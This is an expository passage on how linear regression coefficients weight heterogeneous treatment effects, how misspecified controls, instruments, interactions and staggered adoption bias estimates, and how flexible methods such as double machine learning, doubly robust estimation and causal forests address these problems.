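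The reversal is a problem for a study of the Mothers' Pension program, which paid poor mothers in the United States before the Second World War. The study compares children whose mothers were accepted, 87.5 percent of the sample, with children whose mothers applied and were rejected. One regression estimates that the payments lengthened the children's lives by about 1.7 percent. According to Słoczyński's decomposition, the estimated effect was about 0.9 percent for children of accepted mothers, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and 1.9 percent for children of rejected mothers. The regression puts 78 percent of the weight on the effect for the rejected families, who make up an eighth of the sample.

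### Letting the effect vary

Hazlett and Shinkre (2024), in *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"*, attribute the weights to misspecification, because the regression equation allows only one effect while the true effect differs between strata. They recommend changing the equation instead of interpreting the oddly weighted average it produces.

One remedy is to subtract each control variable's average from it, multiply the result by the treatment, and add these products to the regression. The coefficient on the treatment is then the effect at the average value of the controls, which in this model equals the average effect. A second method, imputation, gives the same answer. The researcher fits separate regressions to treated and untreated people, uses the regressions to predict each person's outcome in the other condition, and averages the differences between treated and untreated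 outcomes. A third method, mean balancing, reweights the treated and untreated groups so that the average of every control in each group matches the full sample. In the two-stratum example, all three methods give an average effect of 3.

All three remedies assume that the outcome with treatment and the outcome without it are each linear in the controls, though their slopes may differ. Hazlett and Shinkre simulated samples of 1,000 people in seven groups, with effects from −9 to 9 that averaged zero. Treatment was rarer in the groups with the lowest effects. The ordinary regression's estimates averaged about 2, while those from the regression with interactions averaged almost exactly zero and varied only about 5 percent more from sample to sample. In another simulation, where the outcomes were curved in the control variable, all three remedies were biased.

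### Freedman and Lin on experiments

The regression with interactions has a history in randomized experiments. Random assignment makes the difference between the two groups' averages an unbiased estimate of the average effect, even when the true relationships are curved. Researchers still add baseline variables to a regression to correct for chance differences between the groups. In 2008 Freedman showed that this adjustment can make the estimate less precise even in large experiments, that it adds some bias in small samples, and that the usual standard errors can be wrong.

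Adjustment can make an estimate less accurate. In an invented experiment, 30 people get job training and 10 don't. Each extra point on a baseline test goes with $4 more in hourly pay among trained people, but the score is unrelated to pay among untrained people. By chance, the trained group averages 0.1 points above the overall mean and the untrained group 0.3 below. The raw difference in pay therefore overstates the average effect of training by $0.40.

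A regression without interactions fits one slope for both groups. Because three quarters of the people are trained, that slope is about $3 per point. Correcting for the 0.4-point gap in scores subtracts $1.20, which leaves the estimate $0.80 too low, twice the error without the adjustment.

The right common slope would have been $1. The trained group's slope should have received a weight of one quarter, the untrained group's share, but the regression gave it three quarters. This is the same reversal as in Słoczyński's theorem. Słoczyński explains that regression is best at predicting outcomes that actually occurred, whereas an effect depends on outcomes that would have occurred under a different assignment. The problem disappears when the two groups are equally large, because the two sets of weights are then the same.

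In a 2013 reply to Freedman, the statistician Winston Lin proved that, in large samples, a regression with a full set of interactions is never less precise than the raw difference, and that standard errors that allow the noise to vary from person to person are valid. In the example, each group gets its own slope and the error disappears. Neither result requires the linear equations to be true, because randomization justifies the causal conclusion and the regression only reduces noise.

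Variance weights can still affect experiments that randomize within blocks, such as schools or towns. Hazlett and Shinkre point out that if the treatment probability differs between blocks, a regression with block indicators gives more weight to blocks where that probability is closer to one half. Interacting the treatment with the block indicators solves this problem too.

### Shocks to an economy

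Macroeconomists can seldom run experiments, but they sometimes observe a shock, such as a surprise change in interest rates, that is unrelated to anything else affecting the economy. To estimate its effect on output a year later, they regress each quarter's output on the shock four quarters earlier. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller let output be an essentially unrestricted function of the shock and all other influences, past, present and future. They show that if the shock is independent of those influences, the slope is a weighted average of marginal effects with Yitzhaki's weights, however nonlinear the function is.

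Earlier versions of the result required a smooth relationship and a bounded shock, but Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller's conditions also cover normally distributed shocks and economies that switch suddenly between regimes. If researchers measure the shock with error, the result still holds up to a scaling factor, as long as the measurement rises on average with the true shock. By contrast, methods that infer unobserved shocks from the non-normal shape of the data can fail badly when the economy is even slightly nonlinear.

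The weights depend only on the distribution of the shock, so they are the same for every outcome and time horizon, and researchers can estimate them. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller do this for four published series of shocks to US government spending. The two series that cover general spending give roughly symmetric weights. The two that capture news about future defense spending put more weight on increases, largely because of one very large value in the third quarter of 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Estimates from those two series mostly describe sharp military buildups, so they are not suited to predicting the effect of defense cuts.

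Adding a squared term to a linear regression can give the estimated marginal effect the wrong sign. Suppose the shock has a standard normal distribution and the true curve is −exp(−x), which rises everywhere while flattening out. The linear regression correctly gives a positive slope. The quadratic regression fits the curve better, but by Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller's formula its estimated marginal effect is proportional to 1 − x, which is negative for every shock more than one standard deviation above average. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller still recommend modeling the curve when the aim is to learn its shape.

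Herbst and Johannsen (2025), in *Discussion of “Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World”*, show that when extreme shocks are more common than under a normal distribution, they get even more weight than their frequency would imply. When the distribution is skewed, the weights peak at the mean, while the most common shocks lie elsewhere. In both cases, the slope can differ from the average marginal effect.

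Herbst and Johannsen are also concerned about sample size. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller's theorem describes what a regression would estimate with unlimited data, but Herbst and Johannsen consider 100 quarters typical of macroeconomic research. They simulated a million samples of that length from a simple nonlinear model and estimated the effect of a shock six quarters later. Stronger nonlinearity sometimes increased the bias and sometimes reduced it, but it consistently made the estimates more variable. The standard errors did not fully reflect this, so the nominal 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value less often. Researchers can therefore be too confident in their estimates even when the regression targets a meaningful average.

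### Which decisions the average can support

Nonnegative weights guarantee that if the marginal effect has the same sign everywhere, the slope has that sign too. This is enough to test a theory that predicts only a direction, for example that surprise interest rate increases reduce output. The slope can also help check a theoretical model of the economy, provided the economist computes the same weighted average inside the model.

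The guarantee no longer holds when the effect changes sign. In the job-training data, the regression gives $794, while Słoczyński's estimate of the average effect over the whole sample is −$6,751. The same problem can arise with a dose. Suppose a drug's benefit at dose T is 4T − T², which rises until T = 2 and then falls, and doses follow the exponential distribution from the pollution example. The regression slope is zero, so the drug looks useless, although its average marginal effect is 2.

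Even when the sign of the effect is certain, its size depends on the policy. In the pollution example, a small equal cut in everyone's exposure reduces harm by 2 per unit of exposure removed. A small equal percentage cut reduces it by about 4 per unit, because people with high exposure get larger cuts. Limiting exposure to 2 affects only the most exposed people and reduces harm by 6 per unit. The regression slope of 4 is therefore right for the percentage cut, double the correct value for the equal cut, and a third too low for the limit. In general, the slope is correct for a small change that shifts each person's exposure in proportion to the weight the regression gives their exposure level, divided by the share of the population at that level.

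For yes-or-no treatments, Poirier and Słoczyński describe the corresponding policy as treating a fraction of each stratum in proportion to its weight. In the two-stratum example, the policy treats everyone in the first stratum and 36 percent of the second. A government that knew the effects would not choose this policy, because people in the second stratum gain five times as much.

This matters more in some studies than in others, and researchers can check how much without looking at outcomes. In the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, a lottery gave people the chance to apply for Medicaid, the public insurance program, and researchers used the lottery as an instrument for enrollment. Poirier and Słoczyński calculate that the original estimates represent 94 percent of the compliers, so the odd weights hardly matter for that group. But compliers were only 29 percent of the sample, so the estimates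 represent about 27 percent of the whole sample.

The weights matter more in a study of 891 households in rural India, some of which had wells that failed. Poirier and Słoczyński find that if only the regression coefficient is known, and nothing about how effects differ, the range of possible average effects on a yes/no outcome, such as whether a household has debt, is at least 43 percentage points wide. They conclude that a cautious researcher should estimate the average effect directly.

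A single average is not enough for some decisions. A doctor choosing a dose has to know where the benefit stops rising, and an agency with a limited budget has to know who gains most. A central bank may want to know whether raising rates has a stronger effect than cutting them. In Herbst and Johannsen's model, increases and cuts can have unequal effects, but if the shocks are symmetric, the weighted average is the same as in an economy where the effects are equal.

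## When linear models give the wrong answer

If a regression coefficient is a weighted average of true effects with no negative weights, it lies between the smallest and largest effects, though it may still be the wrong average for a decision. When the regression includes control variables, this is guaranteed only if the treatment's relationship with them is linear. If that relationship is curved, the coefficient can have the opposite sign from every person's effect, even when the regression includes every confounder.

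### A confounder that acts through a curve

Suppose a drug lowers a symptom score by half a point per unit of dose. The youngest and oldest patients have the worst symptoms, and doctors give them the largest doses. Let C be age, T the dose and Y the symptom score, each measured from a convenient zero point:

```
C = standard normal
T = C² + e
Y = −0.5 T + C² + u
```

The noise terms are independent of age and of each other, and e has variance one. Age is the only confounder, and the researcher has recorded it. Yet a regression of Y on T and C gives dose a coefficient of about +0.17, as if the drug made patients worse.

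The coefficient on dose is the covariance of symptoms with the part of the dose that a straight line in age doesn't predict, divided by the variance of that part. Since young and old patients get equally large doses, the best line is flat, at the average dose of 1. The unpredicted part is therefore C² − 1 + e, with variance 2 + 1 = 3. Its covariance with symptoms is −0.5 × 3 through the drug plus 2 through age, or 0.5, so the coefficient on dose is 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17. The coefficient on age is zero, and dropping age would leave the coefficient on dose unchanged, so a researcher could easily conclude that age doesn't matter.

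Kunievsky splits the coefficient into two parts. Let Δ be the gap between the true average of T at a given C and the straight-line prediction of T from C. Let V be the average variance of T among people with the same C, and D the variance of Δ. Then

```
slope = Cov(Y, T − E[T|C]) / (V + D)      weighted effect
      + Cov(Y, Δ) / (V + D)               misspecification bias
```

In the drug example, Δ is C² − 1, V is 1 and D is 2, so the weighted effect is −0.5 / 3, or −0.17. C² raises symptoms by 1 directly and lowers them by 0.5 through the dose, a net increase of 0.5. The covariance is therefore 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the bias is 1/3. The curve shrinks the drug's effect to a third of its true size, much as random error in recording the dose would, and adds a positive bias, as an omitted confounder would.

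The bias disappears if the average treatment changes linearly with the controls, whatever the shape of the outcome equation. It also disappears if the outcome is linear in both the treatment and the controls. If the outcome is linear in the controls but the treatment's own effect is curved, that curve can be correlated with Δ and bias the coefficient. Kunievsky therefore advises researchers to worry more about how the controls relate to the treatment than about how they relate to the outcome. This advice is practical because researchers can check directly in the data whether the treatment and controls are linearly related.

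Kunievsky's simulations use a million observations each, so chance has almost no effect on the estimates. In one, the treatment rises exponentially with the control and has a true effect of 1, but the regression gives 1.997. In another, the treatment follows a sine wave in the control and has no effect, but the regression gives −0.51.

A more realistic example is estimating the effect of parents' income on their children's schooling while controlling for parents' education. Income rises roughly exponentially with education, so a straight line underpredicts the income of the most educated parents. If their children also stay in school longer for reasons other than income, the coefficient on income includes part of the effect of education. Using the logarithm of income may make its relationship with education linear. But a researcher who reports results for both income and log income with the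 same controls should expect at least one to be biased.

Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller attach a similar condition to their favorable results for macroeconomics. When economists need control variables to isolate a shock, the weights are guaranteed to be nonnegative only if the controls cannot predict the remaining part of the shock, even nonlinearly. They consider this a potentially strong assumption when economists lack detailed institutional knowledge and good data.

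### Instruments with linear controls

Many instruments are valid only after the researcher controls for other variables. Suppose a lottery offers a free year of college to 80 percent of low-income applicants, 40 percent of middle-income applicants and 80 percent of high-income applicants, and the three groups are equally large. A researcher codes income as −1, 0 and 1 and enters it as a linear control. The best line through the three percentages is flat, at 67 percent, so the control doesn't adjust for the differences in odds between the groups.

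Some people, called always-takers, would take the year with or without the offer. They make up half of the middle-income group and a third of each of the others. Compliers, who take the year only if they get the offer, make up a sixth of the middle group and a third of each of the others. Everyone would earn the same without the extra year. Blandhol, Bonney and colleagues (2026), in *When is TSLS Actually LATE?*, use these numbers to show that the instrument estimate equals

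```
9/7 × (effect on compliers) − 2/7 × (effect on always-takers)
```

If the year raises hourly pay by $1 for compliers and $5 for always-takers, the estimate is about −$0.14, although everyone in both groups gains. The estimate is wrong because the flat line puts everyone's chance of an offer at 67 percent. Middle-income applicants get offers less often than that, so they appear to have been unlucky in the lottery. Half of them take the year anyway, and their high pay then counts as the pay of people who lost.

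Blandhol and colleagues call an estimate weakly causal if it is certain to have the right sign whenever the treatment affects everyone in the same direction. For a single instrument that never shifts treatment in opposite directions for different people, they prove that the estimate is weakly causal if and only if a linear regression of the instrument on the controls gives the instrument's exact average at every value of the controls. This is guaranteed when that average does not depend on the controls, as in a simple lottery, or when the regression is saturated, meaning that it has a separate indicator for every combination of control values. Otherwise the researcher has to assume that the average is linear in the controls. Ordinary regression is the special case in which the treatment serves as its own instrument, so the condition there is the same as Kunievsky's.

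The estimate could be wrong even if the year raised everyone's pay by the same amount, because people with different incomes might earn different amounts without it. Textbook treatments avoid this problem by assuming that the untreated outcome is linear in the controls. That assumption is sufficient when effects are equal, but the theory of compliers that researchers usually cite does not include it.

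Saturated regressions are rare. Blandhol and colleagues searched five leading economics journals from January 2000 to October 2018 and found 99 papers that used two-stage least squares with control variables. Five had at least one saturated specification, and only one used saturated specifications throughout. Thirty of the 99 described their results in terms of compliers or local average treatment effects. These researchers had a practical reason to avoid saturation. As *Inference on LATEs with covariates* (2024) explains, the method breaks down when the controls take many distinct values, which they do in most applications.

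To see how much the shape of the controls matters, Blandhol and colleagues re-analyzed thirteen studies, using machine learning to let the controls predict the instrument through curves and interactions. In nine of the thirteen, a statistical test rejected the linear prediction at the 1 percent level. The consequences for the estimates varied widely:

| Study | Linear controls | Flexible controls |
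|---|---|---|
| Years of education and log wages | 0.132 (0.054) | 0.122 (0.053) |
| Slave exports and trust in neighbors | −0.271 (0.088) | −0.071 (0.091) |
| Rule by a queen and war | 0.400 (0.211) | 0.318 (0.240) |

Standard errors are in parentheses. The test rejected linearity in all three studies, but the education estimate hardly changed. The second study, by Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon, had concluded that the slave trade reduced trust in Africa today. With flexible controls, the estimate shrank by almost three quarters and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, although a sizable effect is still consistent with the data. The queens estimate also lost statistical significance, but the original was significant only at the 10 percent level, and the change was small compared with either standard error.

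Among the other ten studies, all but one of those in which the test did not reject linearity had similar estimates with and without the linearity assumption. The exception had only 97 observations, probably too few for the test to detect the curve. A rejected specification is therefore a reason to re-estimate the effect, though the new estimate may be close to the old one.

### Interactions that follow a curve

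Researchers who suspect that an effect varies often multiply the treatment by another variable, called the moderator, and add the product to the regression. This lets the effect change with the moderator, but only along a straight line. *Consequences of model misspecification for the estimation of nonlinear interaction effects* credits the political scientists Jens Hainmueller, Jonathan Mummolo and Yiqing Xu with identifying, in 2019, the harm of assuming this linearity uncritically.

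Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu re-analyzed 46 interaction effects from 22 articles in five leading political science journals. They divided each sample into thirds by the moderator and estimated the effect in each third. The effect changed roughly linearly with the moderator in about 48 percent of cases. In about 70 percent, they could not reject equal effects at typical low and typical high values of the moderator, although the original articles had all claimed an interaction.

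Some of the interactions counted in the 70 percent figure may be real but too small to detect this way, because estimates from separate thirds of the data are less precise than a single line through all of it. The case for error is stronger in individual studies. In one field experiment, researchers published online profiles of randomly chosen Vietnamese legislators and concluded that this made the legislators participate less in provinces with high internet use. When Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu removed four observations, less than 1 percent of the data, the pattern disappeared. By contrast, the finding from a survey experiment on American voters held up well. The threat of losing an election made people angrier the more strongly they identified with their party, and the effect rose in a nearly straight line.

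Dividing the data into thirds has its own weakness. *Interaction Debate*, part of an online guide to data analysis, sets the method against generalized additive models, which fit smooth curves. An example shows why curves matter here. Suppose electricity use rises on both hot and cold days, so that Y = T², where T is temperature in standard units. Humidity has no effect on electricity use but correlates with temperature at r = 0.5, and both variables are normally distributed. A regression of electricity use on temperature, humidity and their product gives the product a coefficient of

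```
2r / (1 + r²) = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8
```

This happens because humid days tend to be warm, when extra heat raises electricity use, while dry days tend to be cold, when extra heat lowers it. Dividing the days into thirds by humidity would not expose the error. The estimated effects of temperature in the three groups would be about −1, 0 and 1, which fall on a straight line and would look like strong evidence of an interaction. Adding T² to the regression reduces the coefficient on the product to zero.

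### Mediation and products of coefficients

In a linear model, multiplying the coefficients along a path gives the effect that runs through an intermediate variable, or mediator. This stops working when the mediator's effect depends on the treatment.

Suppose a training program raises workers' skill by one unit and also awards a certificate, and employers pay for skill only if a worker has the certificate. With skill measured from the average among untrained workers, the model is

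```
M = T + e
W = T × M + u
```

where T is 1 for trained workers and 0 for others, M is skill and W is the wage. Let an experiment assign training at random, and let both noise terms be independent of everything else. Training raises the average wage by 1. How much of this comes through skill? For workers who hold the certificate, the extra skill is worth 1. For workers without it, the extra skill is worth nothing. The two answers differ because skill and certificate only pay off together.

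A regression of wages on training and skill, without their product, gives neither answer. The slope on skill is 1 among trained workers and 0 among untrained workers, and the regression averages the two, weighted by group size. If the experiment trains half the workers, the coefficient on skill is 0.5, and the researcher reports that half the gain comes through skill. If it trains a tenth of them, with the same program and labor market, the coefficient is 0.1 and the reported share is 10 percent.

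Including the product T × M lets the researcher, who then has to specify which one they mean, recover both correct answers. The researcher must still assume that skill and wages have no hidden common causes. Randomly assigning training does not guarantee this, because skill itself is not randomly assigned.

### Several treatments in one regression

Schools in an experiment might assign some students to small classes, some to regular classes with a teaching aide, and the rest to regular classes without one. Researchers commonly estimate both effects in one regression, with an indicator for each treatment and one for each school. Suppose two schools of equal size assign students at random, but in different proportions:

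| | Small class | Class with aide | Regular class |
|---|---|---|---|
| School A | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| School B | 10% | 40% | 50% |

Small classes have no effect in either school. Aides have no effect in school A but raise test scores by 10 points in school B. The regression nevertheless gives small classes a coefficient of about 2.4 points.

To isolate the effect of small classes, the regression has to account for the fact that a student with an aide cannot be in a small class. Among students without an aide, two thirds are in a small class in school A, but only one sixth in school B. The regression applies a single adjustment of 5/12 to both schools, which is too small for A and too large for B. After this adjustment, the small-class variable is negatively related to having an aide in school A and positively related in school B. The two errors cancel if aides have the same effect in both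 schools. Otherwise, the coefficient on small classes includes part of the difference between the aide effects, here 0.24 × (10 − 0).

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2024), in *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions*, call this contamination bias and prove that it arises even when the controls are flexible enough to remove all confounding. Earlier work showed that such a regression with a single treatment gives a weighted average of treatment effects with nonnegative weights, but this result does not extend to several treatments. When they re-analyzed nine applications, they found economically and statistically meaningful contamination in observational studies but less in experiments, where the chance of receiving each treatment varies less from group to group. In the school example, the coefficient would have been zero if schools A and B had used the same proportions, because one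 adjustment would have fitted both.

### Policies that start at different times

Difference-in-differences studies face a related problem when groups adopt a policy at different times and researchers use the usual regression, with its intercepts for each group and period. Suppose one group of states adopts a policy in year 2 and another in year 3. The policy raises an outcome by 1 in its first year and by 4 in its second, and nothing else changes:

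| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early states | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Late states | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The average effect across the three treated entries is 2. The regression gives −0.5.

This estimate is the average of two comparisons. From year 1 to year 2, the early states gain 1 and the late states gain nothing, so the difference is 1, which is correct. From year 2 to year 3, the late states adopt the policy and gain 1, while the early states, which serve as the comparison group, gain 3 because the policy's effect is still growing. The difference is −2, and the average of 1 and −2 is −0.5. Written in terms of effects, the slope is

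```
1 × (early, year 2) − 0.5 × (early, year 3) + 0.5 × (late, year 3)
```

The early states' second-year effect has a negative weight, so a larger effect in that year lowers the slope. If the effect appeared in full at once and stayed constant, the slope would be the average of the effects in the two groups of states. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (Callaway, 2022) traces the failure to a combination of more than two periods, different adoption dates and unequal effects. Newer estimators avoid it by not using already treated groups for comparison.

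*Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2020) shows that in panel regressions with several treatments, each coefficient may put negative weights on its own treatment's effects and also include effects of the other treatments. In the paper's application, one coefficient differed significantly from an estimate that avoids both problems.

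*Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends*, by Chiu, Lan and colleagues, re-analyzed 49 political science studies that used these regressions. Estimators that allow for unequal effects gave results that were qualitatively similar to the originals but much more variable. A few studies showed clear signs that the groups would have followed different trends even without the policy, and many others offered little evidence that the trends would have been the same. Many were also too small to give firm answers once the re-analysis allowed for these concerns. The sign reversal in the example above is a real possibility but does not seem to be typical. Weak evidence for parallel trends and small samples are more common problems in this literature, and a better-weighted average would not solve either of them.

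### Checking a regression

Researchers can detect many of these problems with ordinary regression software, often before they look at the outcome. The most useful check is to predict the treatment, or the instrument if there is one, from the controls, then add squares and products of the controls and see whether the prediction improves. In the drug example, a straight line in age explains none of the variation in dose, but a model that also includes C² explains two thirds of it. Including C² in the main regression changes the coefficient on dose from +0.17 to the correct −0.5.

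A common shortcut is the RESET test, which James Ramsey published in 1969. It adds powers of the predicted values, such as their squares and cubes, instead of powers of each control. Blandhol and colleagues used it in their re-analysis, but none of the papers they surveyed reported such a test for the instrument. The test can miss a curve when there are several controls. For example, if dose rises in a straight line with weight and follows a U shape in age, the predicted values depend almost entirely on weight, so their squares contain little information about age. Adding the square of each control separately avoids this problem. With a large sample, any such test may also reject linearity because of a curve too slight to matter, so it helps to compare the estimated effect with and without the curved terms.

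A second check is to plot the weights. The treatment coefficient weights each person's outcome in proportion to their actual treatment minus the straight-line prediction of it. In the drug example, plotting this difference against age gives a clear U shape instead of a flat scatter. For a yes-or-no treatment, Hazlett and Shinkre show that a treated person gets a negative weight if the predicted probability of treatment is above one, and an untreated person does if it is below zero. Such predictions are a sign that the regression is extrapolating. However, predictions between zero and one don't guarantee a fair comparison, because a group with predictions in that range may contain only treated people.

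The same calculation works for policies with different starting dates. The researcher regresses the policy indicator on the group and period intercepts and looks for treated observations whose actual value is below the predicted value. In the example, the predicted value for the early states in year 3 is 7/6 and the actual value is 1, so their effect gets a negative weight.

Poirier and Słoczyński recommend reporting the inverse of the largest weight alongside the estimate. A weight of one means that a group counts in proportion to its size. If no weight is negative, the inverse of the largest weight is the largest share of the target population that the estimate is certain to represent.

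Binning the data is a third check. In the drug example, regressing symptoms on dose and age separately within each third of the patients by age gives a coefficient on dose of about −0.36 in the youngest third, −0.50 in the middle third and −0.36 in the oldest. All three have the correct sign, unlike the coefficient from the full sample. The outer estimates are still too close to zero because age varies more within those groups, and narrower bins would bring them closer to −0.5.

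Bins also show where the data contain no comparison. In one of the articles that Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu re-analyzed, the treatment was the United Nations Security Council's authorization of American military action, and the moderator was how close the Council's preferences were to those of the United States. Every authorization fell in the lowest third of the moderator. The published line extended across the whole range, but the other two thirds had no authorized cases from which to estimate an effect.

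## Flexible methods for estimating an effect

In the drug example, adding C² to the controls moved the coefficient on dose from +0.17 to the correct −0.5. With real data, a researcher seldom knows that the missing term is a square. Flexible methods estimate the shape of the relationships from the data, but the researcher still has to supply the relevant part of the causal graph and decide which variables are confounders.

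### Polynomials and splines

The oldest approach is to add powers and products of the controls to the regression. The number of terms grows quickly: ten controls give 65 terms with squares and pairwise products, and 285 with all third-degree terms as well. A few extreme observations at one end of the range can also bend the fitted polynomial everywhere else.

Splines avoid this by joining short pieces of curve at points called knots. The simplest spline is a broken line. In the drug example, suppose the researcher lets the slope on age change once, at age zero. The coefficient on dose is then

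```
−0.5 + D / (1 + D)
```

where D is the variance of the part of C² that the fitted curve misses. For a straight line D is 2, which gives the earlier +0.17. For the broken line D is about 0.25, which gives −0.30. A cubic spline can reproduce C² exactly, so D is zero and the coefficient is −0.5.

Too many knots make the curve follow noise. Generalized additive models deal with this by penalizing wiggly curves. They fit one smooth curve per control and add the curves together, so they miss interactions unless the researcher puts them in.

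### Curves between unobserved variables

Psychologists often study traits that they can measure only with imperfect tests. Suppose job performance includes the term 0.3 × intelligence × motivation, where the two traits are independent, normally distributed and have variance one. Each test score equals the trait plus an independent error, and the trait accounts for 80 percent of the score's variance. A regression on the product of the two scores gives a coefficient of 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.19. Errors in both tests shrink the estimated interaction, so it is easier to miss than the effect of a single trait.

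In 1984 the psychologists David Kenny and Charles Judd showed how a second test of each trait can correct this. Let X1 and X2 be intelligence scores, M1 and M2 motivation scores, and Y performance. If all the test errors are independent, then

```
Cov(X1 × M1, Y)        = 0.3
Cov(X1 × M1, X2 × M2)  = 1
```

and the ratio is the true coefficient, 0.3. The full method treats each product of scores as a measurement of the unobserved product. One difficulty is that the product of two normal variables isn't normal, while the usual standard errors and tests of fit for these models assume normality.

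In 2000, Andreas Klein and Helfried Moosbrugger avoided the products with a method called latent moderated structural equations. Among people with the same intelligence, performance is a linear function of motivation, so the scores and performance are jointly normal. The whole population is then a mixture of normal distributions, one for each level of intelligence. The method averages over a grid of levels and finds the coefficients that make the data most likely. It assumes that the traits are normally distributed, and a skewed trait can be mistaken for a curved effect. The researcher also has to choose in advance which squares and products of the traits to include, so the method adds a few terms to the linear model but cannot estimate effects of any shape.

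### Double machine learning

When the controls are observed, machine learning can find the shape of their effects. The starting point is the partially linear model:

```
Y = θT + g(C) + u
T = m(C) + e
```

The functions g and m can have any form, C may stand for many controls, and θ is the effect of the treatment. In *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016), the economist Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues introduced a way to estimate θ.

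A more obvious approach is to alternate between fitting g with a machine-learning method and estimating θ by regressing what remains of the outcome on the treatment. Baiardi and Naghi (2020), in *The Value Added of Machine Learning to Causal Inference*, explain why this naive approach predicts outcomes well but gives a heavily biased θ. Machine-learning methods use regularization to avoid fitting noise, which pulls their predictions toward a simpler function. In the drug example, suppose the fitted curve in age is always 10 percent too flat. Part of the effect of age then remains in the symptom scores. The youngest and oldest patients also get the largest doses, so the regression attributes that part to the drug. The wrong θ distorts the next fitted curve, and the estimate settles at −0.33 instead of −0.5.

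Double machine learning predicts the treatment as well as the outcome. Fuhr, Berens and Papies (2024), in *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Split the data at random into several parts, for example five.
2. Set one part aside. On the other four, train one model to predict the treatment from the controls and another to predict the outcome from the controls.
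3. Apply both models to the part set aside, and subtract the predictions from the actual values to get residuals.
4. Regress the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals. The slope is an estimate of θ.
5. Repeat with each part in turn and average the slopes.

The result depends somewhat on the random split, so Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend repeating the whole procedure, for example 100 times, and reporting the median.

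In the drug example, the best prediction of dose from age is C², which leaves the residual e. The best prediction of symptoms from age is 0.5C², because age adds C² directly and the extra dose takes away half of it. The symptom residual is therefore −0.5e + u. Regressing it on e gives −0.5, and the analyst does not need to specify in advance that the curve is a square.

The method also tolerates imperfect predictions. The table shows the estimates from unlimited data when every fitted curve is too flat by the same percentage:

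| Fitted curves too flat by | Naive approach | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.333 | −0.480 |
| 1% | −0.480 | −0.4998 |
| 0% | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When the predictions become ten times better, the error of the naive method shrinks about eightfold and that of double machine learning about a hundredfold. Double machine learning leaves a small part of the age effect in the symptom residuals and another in the dose residuals, and its bias depends only on products of these parts. If the dose predictions are exactly right, the slope is −0.5 however poor the symptom predictions are. The treatment model therefore deserves the most care, as in ordinary regression.

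Statisticians call an estimating equation Neyman-orthogonal if small prediction errors have no first-order effect on the answer. The standard theory requires both prediction errors to shrink at roughly the rate n^(−1/4), where n is the sample size. With 10,000 people, each error would be about a tenth, and their product would be about a hundredth, which is about the size of ordinary sampling error. The errors of a linear equation shrink much faster, but only if the equation is correctly specified.

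Splitting the data solves a separate problem, which is that a flexible model partly memorizes the noise in its training data. In the extreme case it reproduces every dose and every symptom score, so all the residuals are zero and nothing is left to regress. Milder memorization makes the prediction errors correlate with the noise, which biases the slope. Predicting only for people who were not in the model's training data removes this correlation, and rotating the parts lets everyone's data contribute to the estimate.

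The partially linear model keeps one linear assumption, that each unit of treatment adds the same amount θ to the outcome. When the true effect is curved or varies between people, the slope is the weighted average of marginal effects that Kunievsky derived for regressions with controls. Accurate predictions remove the misspecification bias, but this weighted average may still differ from the average effect. In the earlier example with two strata, where the treatment effects were 1 and 5, double machine learning and ordinary regression would both give 2.06, although the average effect is 3.

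Researchers can estimate a different quantity by changing the final step. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) lists Neyman-orthogonal equations for several quantities, including the average marginal effect of a continuous treatment and the coefficient in a regression with an instrument. The instrument version also uses a flexible model to predict the instrument from the controls, which addresses the problem Blandhol and colleagues found with linear controls. Researchers who use genetic variants as instruments have developed separate methods for curved effects.

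### Doubly robust and targeted estimation

For a yes-or-no treatment, doubly robust methods estimate the average effect itself. The researcher predicts each person's outcome with treatment (Ŷ1) and without it (Ŷ0), predicts the probability p of treatment, and averages the following expression over everyone:

```
Ŷ1 − Ŷ0 + T (Y − Ŷ1) / p − (1 − T)(Y − Ŷ0) / (1 − p)
```

The first two terms are the predicted effect, and the others correct it. In the two-stratum example, suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts an effect of 2.06 in both strata. The correction averages −1.06 in the first stratum, bringing the estimate to 1, and +2.94 in the second, bringing it to 5. The overall average is 3. The correction works because the treatment probabilities are right. If the outcome model is right instead, the prediction errors average zero in each group, so the correction averages zero even if the probabilities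 are wrong.

Keele and Grieve warn that when the outcome and treatment models are both wrong, a doubly robust estimate may be worse than one from a single model. They recommend reporting an estimate from each model alone and one from the two combined. A large gap between these estimates is evidence that at least one model is wrong.

Targeted maximum likelihood estimation, which Mark van der Laan and Daniel Rubin introduced in 2006, makes the correction differently. *Application of targeted maximum likelihood estimation in public health and epidemiological studies* (Smith, Phillips and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps. The researcher first predicts outcomes and treatment probabilities, typically with a weighted combination of several algorithms. The researcher then fits a small regression to measure how strongly the errors in the outcome predictions are related to the treatment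 probabilities, and uses the result to adjust those predictions. Finally, the researcher averages the difference between the adjusted predictions with and without treatment. The method produces one average effect with a confidence interval.

Smith and colleagues found 89 observational health studies that had used the method by the end of 2022, 66 of them from the last four years. Thirty-four of the 89 had an author who was a current or former member of van der Laan's laboratory, but only two of the 17 from 2022 did. The method has therefore spread well beyond the group that invented it.

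### Causal forests

A causal forest estimates how the effect differs between people. *How Do Applied Researchers Use the Causal Forest?* (Rehill, 2024) explains that the method begins with the same residuals as double machine learning. It then grows many decision trees, each of which divides people into groups whose treatment effects differ as much as possible. Each tree typically uses half of its data to choose the groups and the other half to estimate the effects, so that chance patterns in the first half don't inflate the estimates.

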